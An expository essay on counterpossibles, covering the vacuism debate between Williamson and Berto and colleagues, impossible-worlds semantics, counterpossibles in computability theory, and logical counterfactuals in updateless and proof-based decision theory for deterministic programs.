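# Logical counterfactuals and counterpossibles in philosophy and decision theory

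## What is a counterpossible, and why does the standard theory make every one true?

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible, such as "if seven were an even number, it would be divisible by two". Philosophers have disagreed about counterpossibles since the late 1950s, because the leading theory of counterfactuals makes all of them true, whatever the consequent. Researchers who study agents built as computer programs have since met the same difficulty, because a program that evaluates an output other than the one its code produces is evaluating a mathematical impossibility.

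The stock example concerns Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who believed that he had squared the circle: that he had found a way to construct, with straightedge and compass alone, a square equal in area to a given circle. No such construction exists, as Ferdinand von Lindemann's work on the number π established in 1882. Now compare two conditionals:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.
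- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.

Most people hear "would have cared" as false and "would not have cared" as true. Williamson explains why in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. The children were thousands of miles away and had no way to learn about a secret piece of geometry, and even if they had, they had more urgent things to care about. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether anyone can square a circle.

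The example goes back to Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997), though he used a slightly different contrast, between the true "would not have cared" and the false "everything would have been the case". Berto, French and colleagues, who think some counterpossibles are false, use the pair above in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017) and credit it essentially to Nolan. Williamson, who thinks no counterpossibles are false, uses it too. Both sides agree on how the sentences sound but disagree on whether to trust that impression.

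### The closest-worlds theory

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one of them, and in others the dinosaurs survived. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 used possible worlds to say when a counterfactual is true. Lewis's book opens with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. He takes this to mean that kangaroos topple over in every possible state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits (quoted in Arregui 2025, *Counterfactuals*).

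The truth of a counterfactual depends partly on how much other possible worlds resemble ours. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though there are possible worlds in which I strike it in a room without oxygen and it doesn't light. Those worlds differ from ours in the air as well as the striking, so they resemble ours less than worlds that differ only in the striking. Philosophers call this resemblance closeness. They mean similarity in the respects that matter to the conversation, and those respects can change. Whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in Korea depends on whether the speaker is holding fixed the weapons of the 1950s or Caesar's own.

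With these pieces the Stalnaker-Lewis truth condition is short:

"If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if and only if B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true.

Let f(w, A) be the set of possible worlds closest to world w at which A is true, and let [B] be the set of worlds at which B is true. The counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true at w just when f(w, A) ⊆ [B], meaning that B is true at every world in f(w, A). Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world when A is possible, whereas Lewis allowed ties. Lewis also allowed for worlds that get closer and closer to w without end, so that none is closest, and the definition must then be worded more carefully. These differences don't affect the case where A is impossible.

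What happens is this:

1. Squaring the circle is impossible, so there is no possible world at which Hobbes does it.
2. The set f(w, A) collects the closest of those worlds. There are none to collect, so it is empty.
3. "All the closest A-worlds are B-worlds" is false only if some closest A-world is not a B-world. An empty set contains no such exception.
4. So the "all" statement is true, and the counterfactual with it. No step looked at what B was, so the result holds equally for "the children would have cared", "the children would not have cared" and "the Moon would have been made of cheese".

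The oddity comes from the word "all", not from worlds as such. Kocurek observes in *Counterpossibles* that if there are no zebras in his office, then all the zebras in his office are wearing pants. The claim about the zebras would be false only if some zebra in the office were not wearing pants. A sentence that is true because nothing makes it false is vacuously true, and vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true in this way. Lewis accepted this result, saying with what he described as a shrug, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

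Williamson argues that a small repair, such as a rule that a counterfactual is false when its set of closest worlds is empty, would not solve the problem. Suppose that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which make B true, and that whether B is true at worlds where A is false doesn't matter, since the sentence is about what would hold if A did. Then only the set of A-worlds and, within it, the set of worlds where B also holds matter. If A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. One of them is "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have squared the circle", which the proposed repair would make false. But that sentence seems as safe a truth as any, so all counterpossibles are true.

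The argument is valid, so anyone who wants "the children would have cared" to be false has to reject one of its assumptions, usually the restriction to possible worlds. Nolan and others add impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be, and rank those by closeness too.

### Which kind of impossible?

Philosophers generally reserve the term "counterpossible" for conditionals whose antecedents are at least metaphysically impossible, meaning that they could not have been true even under different laws of nature. An antecedent that only breaks the laws of physics, such as one in which a signal travels faster than light, does not usually count. Nor does one that only conflicts with what we know. Williamson's example is "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished". We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless for ever.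 Science does not flourish in the possible worlds where no thinking occurs, so the conditional is false in the ordinary way.

Gold with atomic number 50 is a standard example of a metaphysical impossibility. Nobody can rule it out by logic alone, and chemists had to discover that gold has 79 protons. But on the usual view, having 79 protons is what makes something gold, so nothing with 50 could have been gold. Hobbes squaring the circle is a mathematical impossibility, since it conflicts with what geometers can prove. "It is raining and not raining" is a contradiction, so what it describes is logically impossible.

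These differ in how much ordinary reasoning still applies under the supposition. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, point out that someone who supposes gold to have atomic number 50 goes on using logic as before, and may conclude that gold would still be a metal. Someone who supposes an outright contradiction will find it harder to say which rules of inference still apply. The standard theory treats both cases alike because the set of possible worlds where the antecedent holds is empty in each.

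A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible whose antecedent is a false statement of logic or mathematics, including a false statement about what a given program outputs. These cases matter most for what follows, and people reason with them fairly easily. For example, the question of whether P equals NP is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open in late 2026. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but people still commonly explain that if P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, remark that this conditional would seem just as good the day after someone proved that P and NP differ. On the standard theory, if P and NP do differ, the conditional is already true, but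 only because its antecedent is impossible. The conditional that the Internet's cryptography would become unbreakable if P equalled NP is then true for the same reason.

### Two substitutes from elementary logic

The material conditional, the "if A then B" of elementary logic, can't replace possible worlds in an account of counterfactuals. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it would make every counterfactual with a false antecedent true, and most counterfactuals have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. It is true that she would metabolize food if she were alive today, but false that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz, given what she thought of consumerism. Both conditionals have a false antecedent and a false consequent, so any rule that depends only on whether the parts are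 true must give them the same truth value.

The closest-worlds theory handles the Joplin example easily, because there are possible worlds in which she lives on, and in the nearest of them she eats but does not buy the car. When the antecedent is mathematical, however, the theory always gives the counterfactual the same truth value as the material conditional, because a mathematical statement is true at every possible world or at none. If A is a mathematical falsehood, the counterfactual is vacuously true, and so is the material conditional. If A is a mathematical truth, it holds in the actual world, which Stalnaker and Lewis both count as closer to itself than any other world is, so both conditionals are true exactly when B is.

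The other substitute is to read "if A were the case, B would be the case" as "B can be proved from A together with what we already know". The problem is that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, a rule called the principle of explosion. Let C be "Hobbes squared the circle". What we already know includes geometry, which implies not-C, so adding C gives us both C and not-C. From C it follows that either C is true or the children cared. Not-C rules out the first option, so the children cared. The same steps would also prove that the children did not care. As Soares and Fallenstein note, in a purely formal sense no consequence of a falsehood could then be more valid than any other.

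We can avoid this problem when the antecedent is ordinary. To ask what would have happened had I struck the match, I drop the fact that I did not strike it and keep the facts that it was dry and that the room had air. Nelson Goodman showed in 1947 that it is hard to say in general which facts to keep, but there is usually a sensible choice. Mathematical facts are harder to separate from one another. If I drop "the circle cannot be squared" and keep the axioms of mathematics, I can prove it again from those axioms. I would have to drop some axiom or rule of inference as well, and the question about Hobbes does not specify which.

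### The agent's version

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) bring the problem into decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They consider a deterministic decision procedure, one whose code and input fix its output, in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action. To choose well, it should compare that action with the alternatives, which requires working out what would happen if it selected something else.

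*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, where only money counts. Let A() be the program's output, and suppose that its code, run to the end, yields 10. Then "A() = 5" is a false statement about a computation, just as "2 + 2 = 5" is a false statement about arithmetic. If a cosmic ray struck the hardware, the machine could take the five, but it would then have failed to run its program correctly, and A() would still be 10. "If A() were 5, I would get five dollars" is therefore a logical counterfactual. The standard theory makes it true, but also makes "if A() were 5, I would get a million dollars" true, so an agent cannot use such conditionals to rank its options.

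Decision theorists do not usually rank options by listing true counterfactuals. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and compute each act's expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the outcomes are given the act. The main theories differ over "given the act". Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of evidence and uses ordinary conditional probability:

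EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome), where P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a).

If the agent has an accurate description of its own code, then since A() = 10, it assigns probability zero to A() = 5. It also assigns probability zero to A() = 5 and getting five dollars. To evaluate taking the five, EDT has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined. Conditional probability therefore gives no answer to the question, whereas the closest-worlds theory gave every answer. More knowledge makes the problem worse, because the agent's accurate picture of itself makes the probability zero.

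The obvious fix is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, so that no option has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein give a good counterexample. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, then it has been damaged and would pay a considerable sum to have itself reset. EDT counts that against the best action and may rank the inferior one higher. The conditional probabilities are now defined, but they measure what an action is evidence of, when the agent wanted to know what it would cause.

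Causal decision theory (CDT) aims at exactly that. It ranks acts by their causal effects, and one standard way to make it precise uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, one cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action by hand, and follows the arrows that lead out. This never requires dividing by the act's probability, so it works even when that probability is zero. But the cutting raises two problems. First, a sufficiently accurate description of the world has no separate item labelled "the action", only transistors carrying out code. Second, the cut changes the physical behaviour of one machine and leaves the mathematical fact that A() = 10 unchanged. This hardly matters for the two banknotes, but it matters a great deal if a second machine is running the same program on the same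 input. The calculation then changes one machine's output and holds the other's fixed, although the two cannot differ. Updateless decision theory avoids that mismatch by varying the output of the algorithm itself, but this requires working out what would follow if A() were 5.

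## Are some counterpossibles false?

Non-vacuism is the view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Most non-vacuists add impossible worlds to the closest-worlds theory and leave the rest largely unchanged. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the sick children would have cared" can then be false for the same reason as any other false counterfactual, because the children do not care in at least one of the closest worlds where he squares it.

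### Adding impossible worlds

Nolan proposed this use of impossible worlds in 1997, and Berto and colleagues give a compact version. At a possible world the usual rules apply. For example, "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, and "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. These rules don't apply at an impossible world, where the model assigns a truth value directly to every sentence, however complex. So "it is raining and it is not raining" can be true at an impossible world where "it is raining" is false.

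For each sentence A there is also a relation R_A between worlds. "w R_A w′" means that w′ is just like w except that A holds there. The truth condition is then:

"If A were the case, B would be the case" is true at a possible world w if and only if B is true at every world w′ such that w R_A w′.

R_A must meet two conditions. First, A must be true at every world that R_A leads to, so "if A were the case, A would be the case" always comes out true. Second, if A is true at w, then w must be one of the worlds that R_A leads to, so from A and "if A were the case, B would be the case" we can infer B. Berto and colleagues call an inference valid when it preserves truth at every possible world of every model. Impossible worlds don't affect validity, so the logic of "and", "or" and "not" stays classical.

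Two worlds are enough to make a counterpossible false. Let @ be possible and w impossible, let A be "Hobbes secretly squared the circle", and let R_A lead from @ to w and nowhere else. Then fill in the sentences like this:

| | @ (possible) | w (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes secretly squared the circle | false | true |
| The children cared | false | false |
| The children did not care | true | true |

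We evaluate "if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the children would have cared" at @ by looking at w, the only world that R_A leads to. The children do not care there, so the conditional is false. The conditional with "would not have cared" is true. The third row needs its own entry at w because a sentence can be false at an impossible world without its negation being true.

The model shows that non-vacuism is coherent, but not which counterpossibles are false, since we could equally have written "true" in the second row. To decide which are false, we need to know which impossible worlds are relevant, and proposals have been rough. Williamson discusses one by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno (2013), in which one impossible world is closer than another if fewer of its sentences conflict with the background facts. They break ties by counting how many obvious implications each world preserves.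 Williamson doubts that counting can work when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences, and his doubt seems right.

Nolan was also tempted to add a condition he called the Strangeness of Impossibility, on which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Under this condition, if A is true at some possible world, R_A leads from possible worlds only to possible worlds. Impossible worlds then make no difference to a counterfactual whose antecedent is possible. Adding the premise that the antecedent is possible restores every inference the standard theory allows.

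Strangeness of Impossibility, the condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, is open to doubt because it can conflict with similarity. An impossible world exactly like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared a circle in his room seems far more like ours than a possible world in which no stars ever formed. The conflict affects the conditional "if either Hobbes had secretly squared the circle or no stars had formed, there would have been no life on Earth". Its antecedent is possible, because there could have been no stars, so the condition rules out the world with Hobbes and the conditional is true. If similarity alone determines closeness, the world with Hobbes is closer, and the conditional is false because there is life on Earth in that world.

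Berto and colleagues accept that the condition is "somewhat contentious" if closeness means similarity. They find it more natural if R_A means "other things being equal", because a world that differs from a possible one only in that some possible thing happens should also be possible. This argument is convincing for a struck match, but less so for the either-or sentence, where a secret piece of geometry would leave far more things equal than the loss of every star.

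### The loss of closure

Lewis had a short argument that a contradictory antecedent makes any counterfactual true. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Let A be a contradiction. By the principle of explosion, A entails C, whatever C is.
2. If A were the case, A would be the case.
3. Whatever follows logically from what would be the case would also be the case.
4. So if A were the case, C would be the case.

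Berto and colleagues reject step 3, which is called closure. If they kept it, they would have to accept that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Williamson objects that rejecting closure gives up a strong and simple logic. He also finds it odd that speakers would have picked up a conditional whose logic changes in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible. The reply is that, given Strangeness of Impossibility, closure still holds for possible antecedents, so nothing is lost where the standard theory worked well.

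That reply helps less when nobody knows whether the antecedent is possible. A computer scientist working out what would follow if P equalled NP uses closure at every step. If P and NP differ, the restricted rule doesn't allow any of those steps, and she can't know whether it allows them until she solves the problem. When the antecedent is known to be impossible, the restriction also leaves very little to reason with. On the basic version of the semantics, even "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" can be false.

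Huang and Wen recover part of what was lost. Their Stratified Counterpossible Logic sorts worlds into three layers instead of two. The first contains the metaphysically possible worlds. The second contains worlds that break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic, such as one where water is not H₂O but some other substance, XYZ. The third contains worlds where logic itself fails. A supposition takes us only as far out as it has to:

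- "I missed the bus" is possible, so we stay in the first layer, where water is H₂O. "If I had missed the bus, water would still have been H₂O" is true.
- "Water is XYZ" takes us out of the first layer, so we can no longer assume that water is H₂O. But we stay among worlds that obey classical logic, and closure still holds.
- "Hobbes squared the circle" takes us into the third layer, because Huang and Wen treat it as a logical impossibility. Closure no longer holds.

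The first system allows models in which no world makes the third kind of antecedent true, so the conditional is again vacuously true. A second system, SCP1, rules these models out by requiring every supposition to lead to at least one world. This improves the treatment of the gold and water examples but does little for logical counterfactuals. False mathematics still goes into the layer with no rules, so whether the Hobbes conditional is true still depends on what happens to be true of the children in the chosen model.

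### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, which ancient observers named twice, as the evening star and as the morning star. If two names stand for one thing, swapping them should not usually change whether a sentence is true. But consider:

- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus.
- If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus.

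The first is true because its consequent repeats its antecedent. Berto and colleagues say that the second is false, since the supposition gives no reason to think that a planet would be distinct from itself. They must therefore deny that we can always swap names for the same thing inside a counterfactual. Williamson finds this implausible. Swapping names can make a belief report false, because a person can believe something of Venus under one name and not the other, but a counterfactual is about the planet, not about how anyone thinks of it. He offers an argument that looks plainly valid: if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus; Hesperus is Phosphorus; so if the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Phosphorus.

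Berto and colleagues reply that this argument needs an unstated premise, namely that the rocket could have continued on its course. Given that premise and Strangeness of Impossibility, we only look at possible worlds, where Hesperus is always Phosphorus and swapping the names preserves truth. They also deny that a failure of swapping must involve how people represent things. Philosophers who study what makes what true, for example, often use constructions that aren't about anyone's thoughts but in which swapping still fails.

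This deals with the rocket example, but it leaves a conditional that allows swapping terms for the same thing when the antecedent is possible and forbids it when the antecedent is impossible, although speakers notice no change. Williamson strengthens the objection with "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same shrub. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is true. Replacing the last "gorse" with "furze" gives "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze", which will usually be false on an impossible-worlds account. The reply about the rocket doesn't apply here, because the antecedent is impossible. So even exact synonyms are not interchangeable, and the conditional starts to look like a claim about words. A non-vacuist can accept this result, but it counts against the view.

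### When do we hold arithmetic fixed?

Suppose a teacher asks what 5 + 7 is and a pupil answers 11. It sounds true that if 5 + 7 were 13, the pupil would have got the sum wrong, and false that the pupil would have got it right. Williamson argues that there is an equally strong case that the pupil would have got it right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. The pupil gave 0 right answers, so would have given 1 right answer.

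Berto and colleagues reply that context determines which facts we keep. To conclude that the pupil was wrong, we need to keep only the question, the answer, and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument requires us to keep much more, including the rule that lowering one of the numbers being added by one lowers the total by one. But if we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13, we are already supposing that addition works differently, so we have no reason to keep that rule.

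But mathematicians routinely use ordinary rules of inference to reason from impossible suppositions. For example, the proof that there is no largest prime can be put in counterfactual terms. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (the product of all the numbers from 1 to p, plus one) would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime, so it would have to be prime itself. But it would also be larger than the largest prime, so it would not be prime. This is a contradiction, so there is no largest prime. Williamson points out that each of these conditionals should be true, since the reasoning is sound. Yet there can be an impossible world where p is the largest prime and none of these consequences hold.

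One reply is that mathematicians who say "if there were a largest prime, B would be the case" just mean that B follows from the assumption. Williamson answers that if non-vacuists can explain away the way mathematicians talk, vacuists can explain away the way everyone talks about Hobbes. Berto and colleagues develop another reply at more length, which again appeals to context. In a proof, people hold fixed what they know about adding and multiplying, so the conditionals are true. In a discussion of whether the numbers might run out, they would not hold this fixed, and it could be right to say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

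This describes the two cases correctly but doesn't quite explain them. Even in the proof we can't hold all of arithmetic fixed, because arithmetic includes the theorem that there is no largest prime. We suspend that theorem but keep its premises, whereas with the pupil we suspend the premises too. This is probably because the proof is meant to show that the supposition leads to absurdity, while the remark about the pupil is meant to compare an answer with a different answer key. That seems right to me as common sense, but it is not yet a rule we could apply to new cases.

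Williamson gives an example that can be argued either way, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". This sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, 3 would divide their difference, 1, and therefore every whole number, including 290. Both arguments use ordinary arithmetic, and the context gives no reason to prefer the first.

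Williamson also doubts that context explains our judgments. We easily switch between Caesar with catapults and Caesar with atom bombs, and can hear both readings. It is much harder to hear the proof about primes as a bad argument, even though its conclusion makes the supposition look hopeless and should prompt a switch. This is decent evidence against a free choice of context, though it concerns only one proof that most readers have been taught to accept.

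### A mental shortcut

A vacuist still has to explain why the conditional about the caring children sounds false. According to Williamson, people judge "if A were the case, B would be the case" by supposing A and then judging B. He calls this the suppositional procedure. Without ever considering whether anyone can square a circle, we imagine Hobbes busy with geometry in his room, judge that the children do not care, and accept that they would not have cared. We then reject the opposite conditional because we treat "if A, B" and "if A, not B" as incompatible.

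On this view, the procedure is a heuristic, a quick rule that usually works. When A is possible, "if A, B" and "if A, not B" can't both be true. When A is impossible, both are true, and we wrongly reject one. If A leads to both B and not B, which conditional we reject depends on whether we reach B or not B first. Williamson compares this mistake to our reaction to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false, though logicians count it as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

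Berto and colleagues overstate their case when they object that the only evidence for the shortcut is the judgments it is supposed to explain away. Williamson cites psychological studies in which people treat such pairs of conditionals as incompatible, and in *Heuristics* (2023) he argues that the procedure goes wrong for ordinary "if" as well. Applying it to what we can prove makes "if A, C" true whenever A is false, but applying it to what we can rule out makes "if A, C" equivalent to "A and C", which is false whenever A is false.

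Their counterexamples are better. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both sound true, so people don't always reject one of two conditionals with opposite consequents. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both sound false. The shortcut can't explain that, because people using it reject one conditional only after accepting the other.

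Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, finds a problem closer to home. Williamson also holds that a statement is necessary if and only if it would be true whatever were the case, and that this is how we can come to know what is necessary. Put the two ideas together and try to judge whether it is necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus:

1. We have to accept "if p were the case, Hesperus would be Phosphorus" for every p.
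2. Let p be "Hesperus is not Phosphorus". We accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus.
3. By the shortcut, we therefore reject "if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would be Phosphorus".
4. That is one of the conditionals that step 1 requires, so we judge that the identity is not necessary.

The same steps work for any necessary truth, including 2 + 2 = 4, so they imply that we would judge every truth to be contingent (it could have been false), which we plainly don't. The argument doesn't depend on whether vacuism is true, so changing the logic of counterfactuals won't help. Williamson can reply to it, because he allows that we can resist the shortcut and keep looking for further consequences when someone asks whether A could have been the case. But then the shortcut doesn't guide our judgments of necessity, and he needs to explain when we set it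 aside.

Torza's own repair is to weaken the shortcut. Williamson derives it from the suppositional procedure by assuming that we reject incompatible statements under any supposition. Torza points out that we don't. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza therefore restricts the assumption to consistent suppositions. Step 3 then fails, because the supposition that Hesperus is not Phosphorus is not consistent in the relevant sense, and we are free to accept both conditionals. Torza notes that vacuism can still be true.

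But the repair removes much of what Williamson wanted the shortcut for. Squaring the circle is impossible too, so the weaker rule no longer tells anyone to reject "the children would have cared", and the vacuist again can't explain why it sounds false. The vacuist could reply that people apply the rule whenever a supposition *seems* consistent, as squaring a circle does to someone who isn't thinking about geometry. That would explain the reaction of people who miss the impossibility, but not of those who know the theorem and still hear the sentence as false. It helps even less with "if 5 + 7 were 13", where the impossibility is obvious.

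It is also unclear whether people could follow the weaker rule. Williamson warns against adding exceptions to a heuristic, because a heuristic with exceptions to check is no longer quick. Yet in the same chapter he says that "when 'A' is consistent", the procedure does not lead us to accept both "if A, C" and "if A, not C". That condition is nearly the same as Torza's exception.

### Counterpossibles in science

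If intuitions about Hobbes are suspect, scientific practice might be better evidence. Dohrn's *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles* examines three recent attempts to use this evidence, including Peter Tan's and Matthias Jenny's. Tan (2019) argues that scientists explain things with counterpossibles, such as "If diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have conducted electricity better." On the usual view of what makes something diamond, nothing without those bonds could have been diamond, so the antecedent is impossible. But the conditional seems informative, and it seems false that diamond would not have conducted electricity better without those bonds.

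Dohrn replies that a counterfactual with a possible antecedent would explain the same thing better. For instance, if the same carbon atoms were arranged as graphite, they would conduct electricity well. This counterfactual doesn't require us to suppose that diamond lacked its essential structure.

The example from Jenny (2018) is harder to replace. It comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve. A problem is decidable if some program always gives the correct yes-or-no answer. Three problems that are not decidable are whether a given program will ever halt, whether a given formula is a truth of logic (the validity problem), and whether a given statement of arithmetic is true. Jenny compares:

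- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would also be decidable.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would also be decidable.

The first conditional seems true and the second false. Computability theorists say that problem A reduces to problem B when a solution to B would give a solution to A. The halting problem reduces to the validity problem, but the problem of arithmetical truth does not. If every counterpossible is true, and reduction means what these conditionals express, then all three problems reduce to one another, which is wrong.

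Dohrn, who takes no side on vacuism, answers that theorists need only the impression that one conditional is true and the other false. They get it by asking whether there is a good argument from the antecedent to the consequent that ignores whether the antecedent is possible. There is one for halting, because a known method turns answers to the validity problem into answers to the halting problem, but there is no such method for arithmetical truth. Theorists then replace the impression with a precise definition, on which one problem reduces to another if an oracle machine (an abstract computer with an added device that supplies answers to the second problem) can work out answers to the first. This definition involves no impossible supposition. Dohrn also cites Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2020), who observe that none of Jenny's examples of *denied* counterpossibles comes from the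 writings of mathematicians.

I think this shows that computability theory can do without false counterpossibles. It also counts somewhat against Williamson, because here the supposedly mistaken judgment sorts the problems correctly. A vacuist can reply that the judgment is about whether a method exists, not whether the conditional is true. That reply works because mathematicians have defined the method exactly, which nobody has done in the case of the pupil or the sick children.

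## What goes wrong when a program reasons about giving a different output?

A program that ranks its own options needs a method as exact as the computability theorists' definition, because it can't leave it to context to settle which facts stay fixed. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, each knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff:

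| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

CDT holds the other program's move fixed because neither machine has a causal effect on the other. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. If their shared code had returned "cooperate", they would have got 2 each.

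Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that someone who can reprogram one machine after the copying should make it defect. But they think code that will run on both machines should cooperate, since the payoffs 3 and 0 can't occur.

Cooperating can be better even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability m, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better whenever m is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in such a dilemma with its programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If they match the move they predict, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

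### Varying the algorithm's output

Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed that when an agent considers a different output, it should suppose that every machine running its algorithm gives that output too. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent, each copy then gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so the agent cooperates.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts from an agent with source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and observations. He asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y. So would a program that calls a different piece of code which always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that calls S. The agent then returns the output Y for which this sum is highest:

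Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E ranges over the ways that the programs the agent cares about could run, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai's agent is called "updateless" because it does not update its probabilities on what it observes. In one of his examples, the agent has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent can give up the $100. On tails, a predictor adds $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and considers only that case has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent considers how the output "pay" affects both cases. If the predictor is reliable, the agent pays, because paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

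Dai left the calculation of P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify, and he listed uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. S returns only one output on X, so for every other Y, P_Y depends on a logical counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* examines two ways to evaluate such counterfactuals.

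### A graph with a node for the algorithm

One way to reason about a program giving a different output is to extend Pearl's causal graphs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both are built, but hasn't worked out the answer, can learn what the one on Venus shows by looking at the one on Mars. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this, because it treats the two displays as independent once we know each machine's starting state. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both displays.

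In the dilemma, the added node represents A(), the output of the shared algorithm, and has arrows to both players' moves. To evaluate cooperation, the agent sets A() to "cooperate", which makes both moves "cooperate", and calculates a payoff of 2. Setting A() to "defect" instead gives a payoff of 1.

The graph works because a person who already understood the problem drew it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a general procedure would have to find the algorithm in a raw description of the world. The other player might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or in deliberately obscured code. Or the other player might copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, and then the graph would need arrows to that player's move from both A() and a source of randomness.

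It is also unclear which other mathematical facts should change when A() does. The output of a program that explicitly copies the agent must change too. But no one has a general rule for players that base their moves on a rough model of the agent, or that run different code but tend to reach similar conclusions. Yudkowsky listed much the same gaps in his own theory, though he added that CDT's defenders usually take their counterfactuals as given too.

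An agent should not treat supposing that it chooses an action like observing that choice. As a commenter on *What Program Are You?* notes, an agent that saw a copy of itself choose an action could infer that the action had the higher expected utility, along with whatever facts about the world would make it so. If the agent drew the same inference from only supposing that it chose the action, every option would look like the best one while the agent was considering it.

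### Searching for proofs

The other approach does without the graph. The environment is itself a program that contains the agent, so the agent can look for proofs about what that program returns. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, set out an early version with two short programs, one for the agent and one for the world that calls it. Soares and Fallenstein call their version proof-based UDT. Let E() be the outcome that the environment produces, and read "→" as the material conditional. The search uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

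1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the best outcome, o. For each action a in turn, check whether arithmetic proves "A() = a → E() = o". If it does, return a and stop.
3. If no action passes, go to the next outcome and repeat.
4. If the list runs out, return the first action.

In the dilemma the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search starts with 3 and finds no proof for either action, because the other program always makes the same move as the agent. It then tries 2, finds a proof that if A() is "cooperate", the outcome is 2, and returns "cooperate". No one has to locate the agent in the world, because the proofs trace the effects of its output wherever that output appears.

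No computer could run this search in full, since it requires knowing whether a proof exists. But Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best action rather than a practical method. A more serious limit is that it handles only outcomes that are certain and provable.

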